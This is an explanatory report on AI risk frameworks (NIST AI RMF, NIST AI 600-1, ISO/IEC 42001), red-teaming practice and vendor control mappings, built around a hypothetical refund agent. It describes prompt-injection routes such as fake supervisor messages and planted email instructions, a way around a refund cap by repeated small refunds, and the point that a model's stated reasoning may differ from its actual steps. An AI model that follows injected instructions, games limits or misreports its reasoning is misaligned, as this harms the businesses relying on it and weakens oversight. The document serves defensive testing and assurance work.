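# AI risk and red-teaming frameworks, and how vendors map their controls to them

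## What a framework asks for and what a vendor must show

An AI risk framework is a published document that lists the harms an organisation should consider when it builds or uses AI, the safeguards it should have against them, or both. Government agencies, standards bodies and volunteer groups write frameworks, and legislatures have put some into law. Many also cover red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Vendors, the companies that build or sell AI systems, respond with a mapping, usually a table that links each numbered requirement to something the company does (a control) and a record of it (evidence).

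A vendor can fill in every row of such a table and still show very little. The table's value depends on the links from risk to requirement, to control, to evidence, and finally to a conclusion that the evidence justifies.

### One risk, followed down the chain

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, and this one has a tool for looking up orders and another for sending refunds through the shop's payment system. A vendor built the agent on a language model licensed from another company and wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Refunds of up to $100 on the customer's own order go through automatically, while larger ones wait for a member of staff.

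The risk is an unauthorised refund. A customer could cause one by prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, such as a pasted message that appears to come from a supervisor. The agent could also refund the wrong order by mistake.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells certification for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in what buyers accept as proof. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, describes the risk that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The requirement, which AIUC calls a control objective, is that the agent can use only approved tools, within the limits attached to its identity and task. The controls are software that checks each tool call, a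 cap on the value or rate of transactions and, optionally, human approval for sensitive actions. The evidence is the configuration of those checks, the records of tool calls, and the report of an independent test in which an assessor attempts forbidden actions. The conclusion is a written decision that gives the pass criteria, the findings, the fixes and retests, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place. AIUC leaves that decision to the institution that deploys the agent. This seems right, since neither a vendor nor an assessor can know how much refund fraud a particular shop will accept.

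Any link can fail while the table still looks complete. Suppose the vendor maps its $100 cap on each refund to a requirement for transaction limits. An attacker who gets a $90 refund may be able to get another on the same order, and forty of those would cost the shop $3,600 without exceeding the cap. The cap meets only part of the requirement, which a reader will notice only by asking what it would stop. The vendor also needs a limit on the number of refunds per order or per day.

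### Four kinds of framework

Frameworks differ in what a vendor can show after following them. Guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends practices that anyone may adopt. No outside check is required, so the vendor usually produces a self-attestation, its own statement that it follows the guidance. A certifiable standard sets requirements that an outside auditor can check, and a vendor that meets them receives a certificate. Every certificate has a scope, which defines the exact system, version, risks and period it covers. The scope may be the vendor's general way of managing AI, without any test of a specific task such as issuing a refund.

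A threat list catalogues attacks, such as prompt injection. A security team uses it to choose which attacks to try against the agent, and ends up with test results. Strictly speaking, the list contains no requirements to comply with. A law creates a duty, and the vendor produces the documents that the law requires it to keep, publish or give to an authority. These kinds of framework overlap in practice, since a legislature can reward companies for following guidance and a certifier can build its tests from a threat list.

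### Who asks for mappings

Large buyers set the most concrete requirements. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires a supplier of AI systems to attest every year that it meets Microsoft's data protection requirements, including a section on AI, and to add independent assurance on that section. Microsoft's purchasing tools block new work until the supplier's status is green. For the assurance, the supplier can pay an assessor to check it against the AI section or submit a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Microsoft accepts the certificate because it relies on the standard as "providing close mapping" to its own requirements, so a certified supplier avoids a second audit. Mappings in general appeal to vendors because a vendor with hundreds of customers would rather assemble its evidence once than answer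 hundreds of different questionnaires.

Under the same guide, an assessor's letter to Microsoft must contain no qualifications, and the supplier has to fix every failing before submitting it. The buyer therefore gets confirmation that the supplier passed, but no account of the failings the assessor found earlier.

Insurers' position is less clear. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that let an insurer exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The clauses concern bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all of them use the clauses yet. A mistaken refund is none of these types of harm, so the shop would probably look to its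 cyber policy. But Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that most cyber policies envisage a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, and an agent that refunds the wrong order with its own valid credentials does not fit that description well.

An insurer that wants the business needs a way to tell careful firms from careless ones. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan write that underwriters of professional liability cover have begun to use questionnaires to request evidence of AI governance, and that firms with strong controls are likely to get better terms. But an interviewee in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standardised or decisive criterion and called it "directional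 rather than formalized". A mapping may help a firm get cover, but it would be rash to promise a lower premium.

Regulators take an interest in mappings because of outsourcing. FSB (2026) consulted from 10 June to 22 July on draft sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, and AIUC responded to that draft. Orrick (2026), a law firm, counts 12 practices in the draft, including managing risks from third-party AI. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reported the release of the resulting report in October. A bank that buys the refund agent has to account for a system that one company built on a model that another trained. The bank cannot inspect most of this itself, so the vendor's mapping is the obvious thing to ask for.

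### Red-teaming and its neighbours

NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as an organised effort to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. This definition is broad, and people use the term even more loosely. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that trying to trick a chatbot with clever prompts is more like stress testing than traditional red-teaming in cybersecurity. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises current work for concentrating on flaws in individual models and overlooking how models, users and surroundings interact. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the word "red-teamed" in a vendor's table unless the vendor also states what the testers attacked, how often they tried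 and how often they succeeded.

Three other activities sit close enough to cause confusion:

- A **benchmark evaluation** runs a fixed set of inputs and scores the outputs. For the refund agent that might be 500 ordinary customer requests with known right answers. It suits comparisons between versions, but nobody adapts to what the agent does.
- A **penetration test** attacks conventional software: the login page, the payment interface, the server. OWASP's *AI security testing*, from a volunteer group that writes security guidance, treats it as a separate strategy and recommends combining it with red-teaming where agents are involved.
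- An **audit** compares an organisation with written criteria. The auditor reads configurations, samples records and interviews staff, and may never attack anything.

NIST has run one small pilot in which the choice of test made a visible difference. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing: preset prompts to confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming to stress the application, and field testing to watch people in regular use. For a meal planner, the preset prompts included a request for a Fourth of July menu that allowed for a nut allergy. Red-teamers tried to get recipes with prohibited ingredients out of it. Field testers just planned a meal. NIST (2025) published scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

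| Application | Preset prompts | Red-teaming | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so scores in the table can be compared only within a row. Each application did worst on a different test, partly because the red-teaming and regular-use scores include the testers' own questionnaire answers, while the preset-prompt score uses only trained annotators' labels. On the annotators' labels alone, the TV guide does slightly worse under red-teaming (3.75) than in regular use (3.58). Three applications and a handful of preset prompts are too few to show which test is harshest in general. But a vendor that gave its customer only the preset-prompt result for the travel planner would have reported the 0.72 and left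 out the 2.88.

### The model, the product and the deployment

All three of those tests, including the one NIST calls "model testing", were run on finished applications. Vendors' evidence often concerns something other than a finished application, so it matters exactly what was tested.

Suppose first that they attack only the underlying language model. They learn how readily it follows injected instructions, which matters because a model that resists most attacks will send fewer bad requests to the refund tool. But the model alone has no refund tool or $100 cap, and its developer may not know about the shop. AIUC correctly states that an assessment of the foundation model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled", though it would gain from buyers believing this.

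Testing the configured product means testing the model together with the vendor's prompt, filters, tools and limits. Testers can then check whether an attacker can get more than $100 out of it. OWASP recommends bypassing the model and sending forged tool calls straight to the software that controls access. If the payment software rejects a $150 refund, the cap holds even when an attacker completely fools the model, but if the cap is only written in the system prompt, nothing enforces it once an injection succeeds. OWASP also recommends testing long conversations separately from single messages, because a safeguard that works on the first turn may fail by the tenth. It asks for success rates instead of a single pass or fail, because the same attack can fail once and work the next time.

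The live deployment's current settings may differ from those the vendor tested. The shop may have raised the cap to $500. It may have let the agent read incoming email, which gives attackers a new place to plant instructions. The vendor's test of the $100 version did not cover either change. OWASP therefore tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and AIUC lists the changes that should trigger a targeted reassessment, including a new model version, a new tool, different credentials and a higher transaction limit.

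### Good design and actual operation

Even a test of the right system doesn't show whether the control works day after day. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, distinguishes design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent the error when competent people run it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it does run that way. The standard was not written for AI, but the distinction carries over fairly easily. A $100 refund cap that permits forty refunds of $90 has a design flaw. If an engineer switched off the cap during a holiday sale and forgot about it, that would be an operating failure, even if the design was sound.

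The PCAOB also ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily give. From least to most, they are asking people, watching the work, reading the documents, and performing the control again. Under the standard, asking people is not sufficient by itself. For the refund agent, these tests would mean asking the engineer about the cap, watching a staff member handle a $150 request, reading the configuration and the log, and submitting a $150 refund to see what happens. Testing over a longer period also gives more evidence.

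Software buyers will find the same division in SOC reports, in which accountants assess a service provider's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report covers design and operation over a period, typically six to 12 months. In its example of Type 2 testing, the auditor samples employees who have left and confirms that the company revoked their access. The equivalent for the shop would be to sample refunds above $100 from the past six months and look for the staff approval for each.

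However, a log that shows no unauthorised refunds for six months could mean that the cap works or that nobody tried to beat it. A red-team exercise can distinguish between these explanations, but only for the version and days it covered, so the vendor has to rely on the log for the rest of the year. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working, although it accepts that an effective control may show an occasional deviation.

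AIUC advises institutions to log tool calls with their parameters and results, the permissions used and any human approvals. It also advises them to treat the model's written reasoning as unverified, because it may differ from the steps the model took. For a disputed refund, the shop would want the amount, the order number and whether the cap allowed the call. The model's account of why the customer deserved the money would, at most, give investigators something to check.

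## Voluntary guidance: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress instructed NIST to develop an AI Risk Management Framework. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the framework as voluntary. The framework covers any kind of AI in any sector.

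The framework is voluntary, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, and that some state legislatures have written it into law.

### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions. Govern concerns the whole organisation, including its policies, division of responsibility and list of the AI systems it runs. The other three usually concern one system: the organisation works out what the system is for and what harm it could do (Map), tests for that harm (Measure) and decides how to respond (Manage). The Map function is unrelated to the mappings that vendors draw up. Each function divides into categories and then subcategories. The 72 subcategories are the numbered statements that a vendor's table can cite.

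All four functions would apply to the online shop's refund agent. Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, which would include the agent. Under Map 5.1, the shop would estimate how likely a false refund is and how much it would cost. A red-team exercise would fall under Measure 2.7, which covers security. Manage 2.4 calls for a way to switch the agent off when it misbehaves, and for someone to be responsible for doing so.

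The subcategories describe outcomes and leave the method open. Under Measure 2.7, the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. On a literal reading, a vendor meets this by testing its agent and documenting the results, even if every attack succeeded. Measure 2.6, on safety, is stricter because the remaining risk must not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. But each organisation sets its own tolerance, so two vendors with the same agent and test results could truthfully give opposite answers about whether they meet it.

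NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions in the framework "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order. This makes sense for guidance that has to suit both a hospital and an online shop, but it is awkward for vendors because their customers often want a checklist. A vendor that claims to have met "72 out of 72" is using the framework as a score, which NIST did not design it to be.

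The framework also names seven traits of trustworthy AI. In NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a trustworthy system has:

- validity and reliability, so that it does its job and keeps doing it
- safety for the people it affects
- security against attack, and resilience when something goes wrong
- transparency about how it works, and someone accountable for it
- outputs that people can explain and interpret
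- protection for personal data
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

The traits can conflict. If the shop keeps every customer conversation in full, it can account for each refund more easily, but it also holds more personal data that could leak.

### The twelve risks in the generative AI profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and the document number NIST AI 600-1. The order's rescission in January 2025 did not withdraw NIST's guidance. The profile defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

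| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to self-harm or break the law |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data, or the re-identification of anonymous people |
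| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing resources that training and running models consume |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or unwarranted aversion to it |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns |
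| Information security | Easier hacking with AI's help, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copies of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual abuse imagery of children and non-consensual intimate images of adults, among other things |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from third parties that nobody has vetted or can trace |

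NIST limited the list to risks for which it saw evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It also focused on four topics from its public working group: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where content came from). Provenance features heavily, even in the security subcategory, Measure 2.7, where four of the nine suggested actions mention it and one is about red-teaming.

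An unauthorised refund fits none of the twelve categories well. Information security is the closest, since NIST discusses prompt injection there and warns of consequences for connected systems. But the category's definition lists damage to the AI system's availability, training data, code or model weights, and doesn't mention a shop losing money. A vendor could reasonably file the refund risk under information security anyway, but it should explain the choice, because another vendor might file it under confabulation or leave it out. Most of the categories suit systems that produce content better than systems that act. Dhiman describes a widening gap between agents and the main governance frameworks, including NIST's, and mentions community proposals for a separate profile on agents.

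### One red-teaming action, part by part

The profile suggests more than 200 actions, each with a code that links it to a subcategory of the main framework. In MS-2.7-007, "MS" stands for Measure, "2.7" is the subcategory on security and resilience, and "007" marks the seventh action under it. Some of the framework's 72 subcategories have no actions in the profile, so for those a vendor has only the main framework and NIST's accompanying Playbook to work from.

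The action itself is a single sentence that recommends red-teaming against three groups of attacks:

- **Abuse of the system to attack others.** NIST's examples are malicious code and more convincing phishing messages. A tester might ask the refund agent to write a fake security alert in the shop's name.
- **Attacks on generative AI.** The only example is prompt injection, which is the main threat to the refund agent.
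- **Attacks on machine learning in general.** The examples include data poisoning, which is tampering with training data, and model extraction, which is copying a model by querying it. An attacker may also try membership inference, to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, or send "sponge" inputs that waste computing power.

NIST tags the action with three of the twelve risks: information security, harmful bias, and dangerous or hateful content. At the end of the subcategory, it lists the kinds of work the actions may belong to, including deployment, monitoring and testing but not development, although a model's developer is best placed to deal with several attacks in the third group. The refund agent's vendor can test for prompt injection, but if it licenses the model, it is unlikely to discover whether someone poisoned the training data years earlier. For that part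 of the action, an accurate table would cite the developer's evidence or record a gap.

The attacks named in MS-2.7-007 are only examples, and it sets no number of attempts or pass mark, so a vendor could cite it after trying ten prompts. Other actions fill some of these gaps. MS-1.3-003 calls for testers who did not work directly on developing the same model, and MS-2.8-002 calls for a record of the instructions they received. Under MS-2.7-006, the organisation measures how often it carries out the recommendations from its security checks. MS-4.2-001 recommends adversarial testing at regular intervals. For the pass mark, GV-1.3-002 recommends that each organisation set minimum thresholds and review them when it decides whether to deploy.

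Red-teaming also appears outside the security subcategory. MS-2.10-001 recommends it for privacy, for instance to see whether a model reveals personal information. MS-2.11-002 recommends it for bias, using prompts that change only one detail about a person. For the refund agent, testers could send the same complaint under different customers' names and compare the decisions. A vendor that has tested only for prompt injection can cite MS-2.7-007 but not the other two.

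### Who should attack the system, and when

NIST gives its fuller account of red-teaming in an appendix to the profile, where it classes the practice as "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups and field tests, although red-teaming grew out of cybersecurity. This classification explains the emphasis on who takes part. NIST links the quality of the results to the testers' background and expertise, and recommends diverse teams that know the subject and understand the social setting in which people will use the system.

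NIST's generative AI profile describes four kinds of red team. Members of the public bring their own experience as likely users, and NIST expects this to work better with large groups. Experts bring knowledge of a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. A combined team can have experts check or rewrite the prompts that members of the public came up with. In a human-AI team, an AI system does some of the attacking, which can cost less than using people alone. NIST adds that humans and AI may be good at eliciting different harms, so a human-AI team isn't automatically a substitute for an all-human one.

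Red-teaming can take place before or after release, but the appendix covers only pre-release work. NIST warns that current pre-release testing methods may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting where people will use the system. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards may reveal little about whether it is reliable in ordinary work, and laboratory results may not carry over to real conditions. NIST also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before using them in decisions.

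The appendix also implies that red-teaming cannot measure how likely a harm is in practice. NIST says field tests with large groups of users can estimate this likelihood, but makes no such claim for red-teaming. That is right, because red-teamers are trying to cause failures. If testers win a false refund from a shop in 5 of 100 attempts, the result suggests that a determined person probably needs about 20 tries, not that 5% of the shop's customers will get one.

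Some researchers think red teaming leaves more basic questions unsettled. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), from the Data and Society Research Institute and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It raises the questions of who gets to define bad behaviour by a model, and whether public exercises protect the public or use it as a resource. The first question matters in practice to a company selling a refund agent. An agent that refuses a legitimate refund to a customer who writes poor English has failed that customer, but a team told to look only for stolen money would not record the failure.

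### The exercise at CAMLIS

In October 2024 a group of red-teamers tested the profile as a rubric by attacking several AI systems and then judging how useful NIST's categories had been. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised the exercise with a US government partner at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account and does not name the partner. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies the event as part of NIST's ARIA programme, which also produced the scores for the travel planner, TV guide and meal planner in the table above.

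The ARIA pilot supplied the testers. In September and October 2024, any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol in an online contest, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in those same three roles. The organisers then selected the CAMLIS team from the 30 highest scorers. NIST's profile treats the general public and experts as different kinds of red team, and the contest was a cheap way to find skilled attackers among the public. It may also have favoured people who were good at the tricks that worked on those three applications.

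At CAMLIS, red-teamers tested office productivity tools that four companies or other model owners had volunteered. The tools' abilities included turning text into video and answering questions from a set of documents. Working in two teams through a purpose-built interface, the red-teamers had to make the systems produce outputs that violated any of six risk categories, and to assess how well those categories served as a guide to red-teaming. The profile has twelve risks, so the exercise could test at most half of them.

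The Decoder reports that about 40 participants found 139 new ways to break the systems in two days. The figure of 40 is hard to reconcile with a team drawn from 30 people. It may include staff from the companies whose systems were under attack, but this isn't clear from either account. The 139 findings show that skilled people could quickly find many weaknesses in the systems. But without the number of attempts, the severity of each failure and the split between the four targets, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether one bad product accounts for most of the findings.

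Wired reported in August 2025 that participants in the exercise considered some of NIST's categories too vague to use. That could easily happen with "human-AI configuration," which includes over-reliance on a system. A tester can compare a chatbot's insult with the definition of hateful content, but over-reliance develops in a user over weeks, so the tester can't count any single output as a violation. Two teams using that category would probably count different things.

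The organisers had some reason to expect the complaint. Kennedy and colleagues set up the exercise partly to address the criticism that common lists of AI harms are too general for a particular setting, and they cite Kennedy's own earlier work for that view. But NIST thanks one of the co-authors, Reva Schwartz, as a contributor to the profile, so the group were not all outside critics. The finding is hard to check because the participants' examples are not public.

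The red-teamers wrote a report that NIST never published. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post that places the matter in January 2025 and tells readers to "draw your own conclusions". A new administration took office that month. The Decoder also reports political reasons for not publishing the report. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the participant infers the motive from the date, and neither account shows who made the decision.

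A company that maps its tests to the profile has to decide what counts as a failure in each category. The report might have helped by showing where experienced testers could not agree. Kennedy and colleagues later described the design at a workshop, but their short paper gives no failure counts and does not assess individual categories.

NIST has published other test results, including the ARIA pilot scores. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), discusses a competition to attack AI agents. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. It will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). That sounds closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming, and grading a model would not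 test the refund agent's tools and limits.

### Claiming alignment without a certificate

Since NIST certifies nobody, the claim that a product "aligns with the NIST AI RMF" is a self-attestation. It can rest on a year of testing or on one meeting. What a customer can check depends almost entirely on how much detail the vendor puts into its mapping. Here are two ways in which the refund agent's vendor might fill in the same row, with invented figures:

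| | Thin version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | NIST AI RMF, Measure | MS-2.7-007 in NIST AI 600-1, July 2024 |
| Control | Regular AI red-teaming | $100 cap and a limit of one refund per order, both enforced by the payment software |
| Evidence | Report available on request | 400 prompt injection attempts on release 3.2 in October 2026. Six led the agent to request a forbidden refund, and the payment software blocked all six |
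| Gaps | None listed | No tests of incoming email. Data poisoning left to the model's developer |

A customer can do very little with the thin version. It cites a whole function of the framework, and "regular" could mean once every three years. Its control column also lists red-teaming, which is a test and does not by itself stop a refund.

The fuller version gives the shop several things to check without special access. The shop can confirm that release 3.2 is the release on offer. It can ask whether its agent will read email, which the tests did not cover. It can also submit two refund requests for one order in a trial account and see whether the second fails. The six successful injections make the row more believable because they show that the testers got past the model and that the payment software then worked as intended.

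The customer cannot tell from the row whether the 400 attempts were inventive or minor variations on one weak prompt. The row also does not identify the testers, whose instructions and independence from the developers matter, or show that the cap stayed on after October. A customer who cares about these points has to request the full test report and configuration history, or pay someone to repeat the attacks.

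Vendors don't have to build their mapping from nothing. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of controls that companies can adopt, comes with a published table that links its controls to the profile's action codes. Each link has a type and a number for its strength. The first six actions under Govern 1.3 show the range:

| Action in the profile | Type of link | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-001, factors for sorting systems into risk tiers | No relationship | 0 |
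| GV-1.3-002, minimum thresholds before deployment | Intersects with two controls | 5 for each |
| GV-1.3-003, a test plan for dangerous capabilities | Subset of one control | 10 |
| GV-1.3-004, views of affected communities on unacceptable use | Intersects with one control | 5 |
| GV-1.3-005, an up-to-date ranking of risks | Intersects with two controls | 5 for each |
| GV-1.3-006, a review of risk tolerance | Intersects with one control | 5 |

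"Subset" means the control covers everything in the action. "Intersects" means the two overlap, so a company that runs the control has done some of what NIST suggests and still needs to identify the rest. Only one of the six actions is fully covered. The table lists GV-1.3-001 as having no applicable control in the catalogue.

This is better practice than a column of ticks, and it would be good if vendors copied it. However, the table only compares two texts, so it cannot show that any particular company runs the controls. A vendor that pastes it into a customer's questionnaire has shown how the texts match but has given no evidence of its own controls. A vendor could also drop the column of link types, which would make every partial match look complete.

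Common formats for public documents might make such claims easier to compare. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes draft guidance and templates for companies' public documents about their AI systems. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to pass a final draft to a standards organisation. Templates would help a buyer find the tested version and the known gaps in the same place for each vendor, although vendors would still fill in the templates themselves.

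### A framework under revision

NIST says on its website that it is revising version 1.0 of the framework, but it appears not to have released a revised text by early December 2026, almost four years after the original. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

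The affected wording includes Map 1.2, which calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity. The instruction concerns the main framework, but it could also affect the profile, whose twelve risks include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. If NIST narrows or drops any of these, some of a vendor's controls may no longer correspond to a numbered action. Deleting those controls would be a mistake, because the risk to the vendor's customers would be the same as before.

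NIST has begun to change its vocabulary. Its long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that new title when NIST last modified it on 30 September 2026, though the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. "SI" in a recent NIST document may therefore mean AI rather than a far more powerful class of system.

NIST is also still working on additions. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to limit the damage, with comments open until 18 December. The draft covers the same field as the attacks in MS-2.7-007 but focuses on agents and includes a separate index of attacks on them. For the refund agent's vendor, it is a better source of test ideas than the single prompt injection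 example in the 2024 profile, though no action code refers to it yet.

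## A certified management system: ISO/IEC 42001

An outside auditor can certify a vendor against ISO/IEC 42001, an option that NIST's framework does not offer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) defines a management system as the connected elements through which an organisation sets policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. For the refund agent's vendor, the system would include the AI policy, the list of known risks, the procedure for releasing a new version and the people who have to approve it.

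An auditor who certifies the vendor confirms that these things exist and that staff follow them, but not that the agent resists attack. According to a note in the standard, controls may not always have their intended effect, so a certified company may well have some that don't work.

### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. These have the same headings as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company certified to one of them can extend its existing procedures.

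Clause 4 requires the vendor to work out its context, including what its AI systems are for, which laws and contracts affect them, and whether climate change is a relevant issue. The vendor must also identify its own role, since the standard applies differently to a company that builds AI and one that only uses it. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 covers planning, and clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and documents. Under clause 8, the vendor carries out its plans and repeats its assessments. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews. Clause 10 requires the vendor to correct any failure to meet a requirement and deal with the cause.

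The planning clause calls for two assessments that are easy to confuse. One is a risk assessment, in which the vendor identifies what could go wrong and decides which risks are acceptable. The vendor sets the criteria for that decision itself, as it does under NIST's framework.

The impact assessment is a documented process for identifying and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on doing one. Refund fraud mainly costs the shop money, so it belongs in the risk assessment. If the agent wrongly refuses customers who write poor English, the harm falls on them, so it belongs in the impact assessment.

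### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, numbered A.2 to A.10. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, from a consultancy, summarises their subjects. The examples in this table apply them to the refund agent's vendor:

| Objective | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | A written AI policy that management reviews |
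| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | A way for staff to report concerns about the agent |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | A record of the model, data and tools the agent depends on |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | An assessment of harm to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Tests before release, and logs afterwards |
| A.7 Data | 5 | A record of where any training data came from |
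| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Instructions for shops, and a channel for reporting harm |
| A.9 Responsible use | 3 | A definition of the agent's intended use |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | An agreed split of duties between the model's developer, the vendor and the shop |

A company does not have to adopt all 38 Annex A controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* explains that under clause 6.1.3, the company first chooses how to treat its own risks, then compares its choices with Annex A to check that it has not left out anything necessary. It can also add its own controls.

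The company records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. The refund agent's vendor might exclude some of the data controls because it licenses its model and does no training. That reason would stop being valid if the vendor fine-tuned the model on old customer conversations.

The statement is a mapping, and it has an advantage over the thin NIST row in the previous section because the company has to explain what it left out. But a control marked "applicable" may not be fully in place. A sample row in Aona AI's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template* is marked "In progress" because logging is live for a customer chatbot but scheduled for a later quarter for two internal assistants. Aona AI, which sells AI governance software, tells companies that auditors prefer a realistic statement with a credible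 plan to one that claims everything is done. That is sensible advice, but a buyer who sees only the "applicable" column could credit the vendor with logs that do not exist yet.

Not all companies publish their statements. SAP has a public page for its statement, which it describes as an outline of the controls and policies in its AI management system. If a vendor offers only the certificate, the customer should ask for the statement, since it is the document that shows which controls were in scope for the audit.

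### From scope to surveillance

A company seeking certification first decides the scope of its management system. Clause 4.3 lets it set the boundaries itself, provided that it considers its circumstances and the people affected, and writes the scope down. The scope could include every AI system the company sells or just one.

Many companies then pay for a gap assessment to find which requirements they don't yet meet. BSI (2025), a British certification body, offers one as a voluntary step before the formal audit. Because a certifier will later judge the same system, it may check the client's scope and readiness but may not recommend specific solutions. For example, it can tell the refund agent's vendor that the impact assessment is missing, but the vendor has to get help writing one elsewhere.

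The audit has two stages. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor reviews the management system's documents and design in stage 1 and evaluates how well the system operates in stage 2. This is close to the distinction accountants make between design and operating effectiveness, applied to the whole management system.

Auditors work from samples. For the refund agent, an auditor might pick three of the past year's releases and ask for the risk assessment, the test report and the approval for each. If the vendor's procedure requires a manager's signature and one release has none, the auditor records a finding. The auditor might also interview the engineer who runs the tests, read the minutes of a management review, or follow one customer complaint from receipt to correction.

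ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides nonconformities, which are findings that a requirement has not been met, into major and minor. A company must correct any major nonconformity before it can receive a certificate, but for a minor one the certifier only needs to accept a plan to correct it. A newly certified company can therefore still have unresolved minor nonconformities, which a buyer would have to look for in the audit report.

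The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. For example, the Danish company Auditdata (2026) has a Statement of Applicability dated 12 March 2026. Its on-site audit ended on 2 April, and the certifier made its decision on 9 April. The certificate runs until 8 April 2029, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

Only three weeks separated that version of the statement from the end of the audit, but it was version 02, so the company may have been running the same controls for much longer. The certificate does not show how many months of records the auditor examined. A SOC 2 Type 2 report states the period it covers, which makes it better evidence that a particular control kept working.

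### Rules for the certifiers

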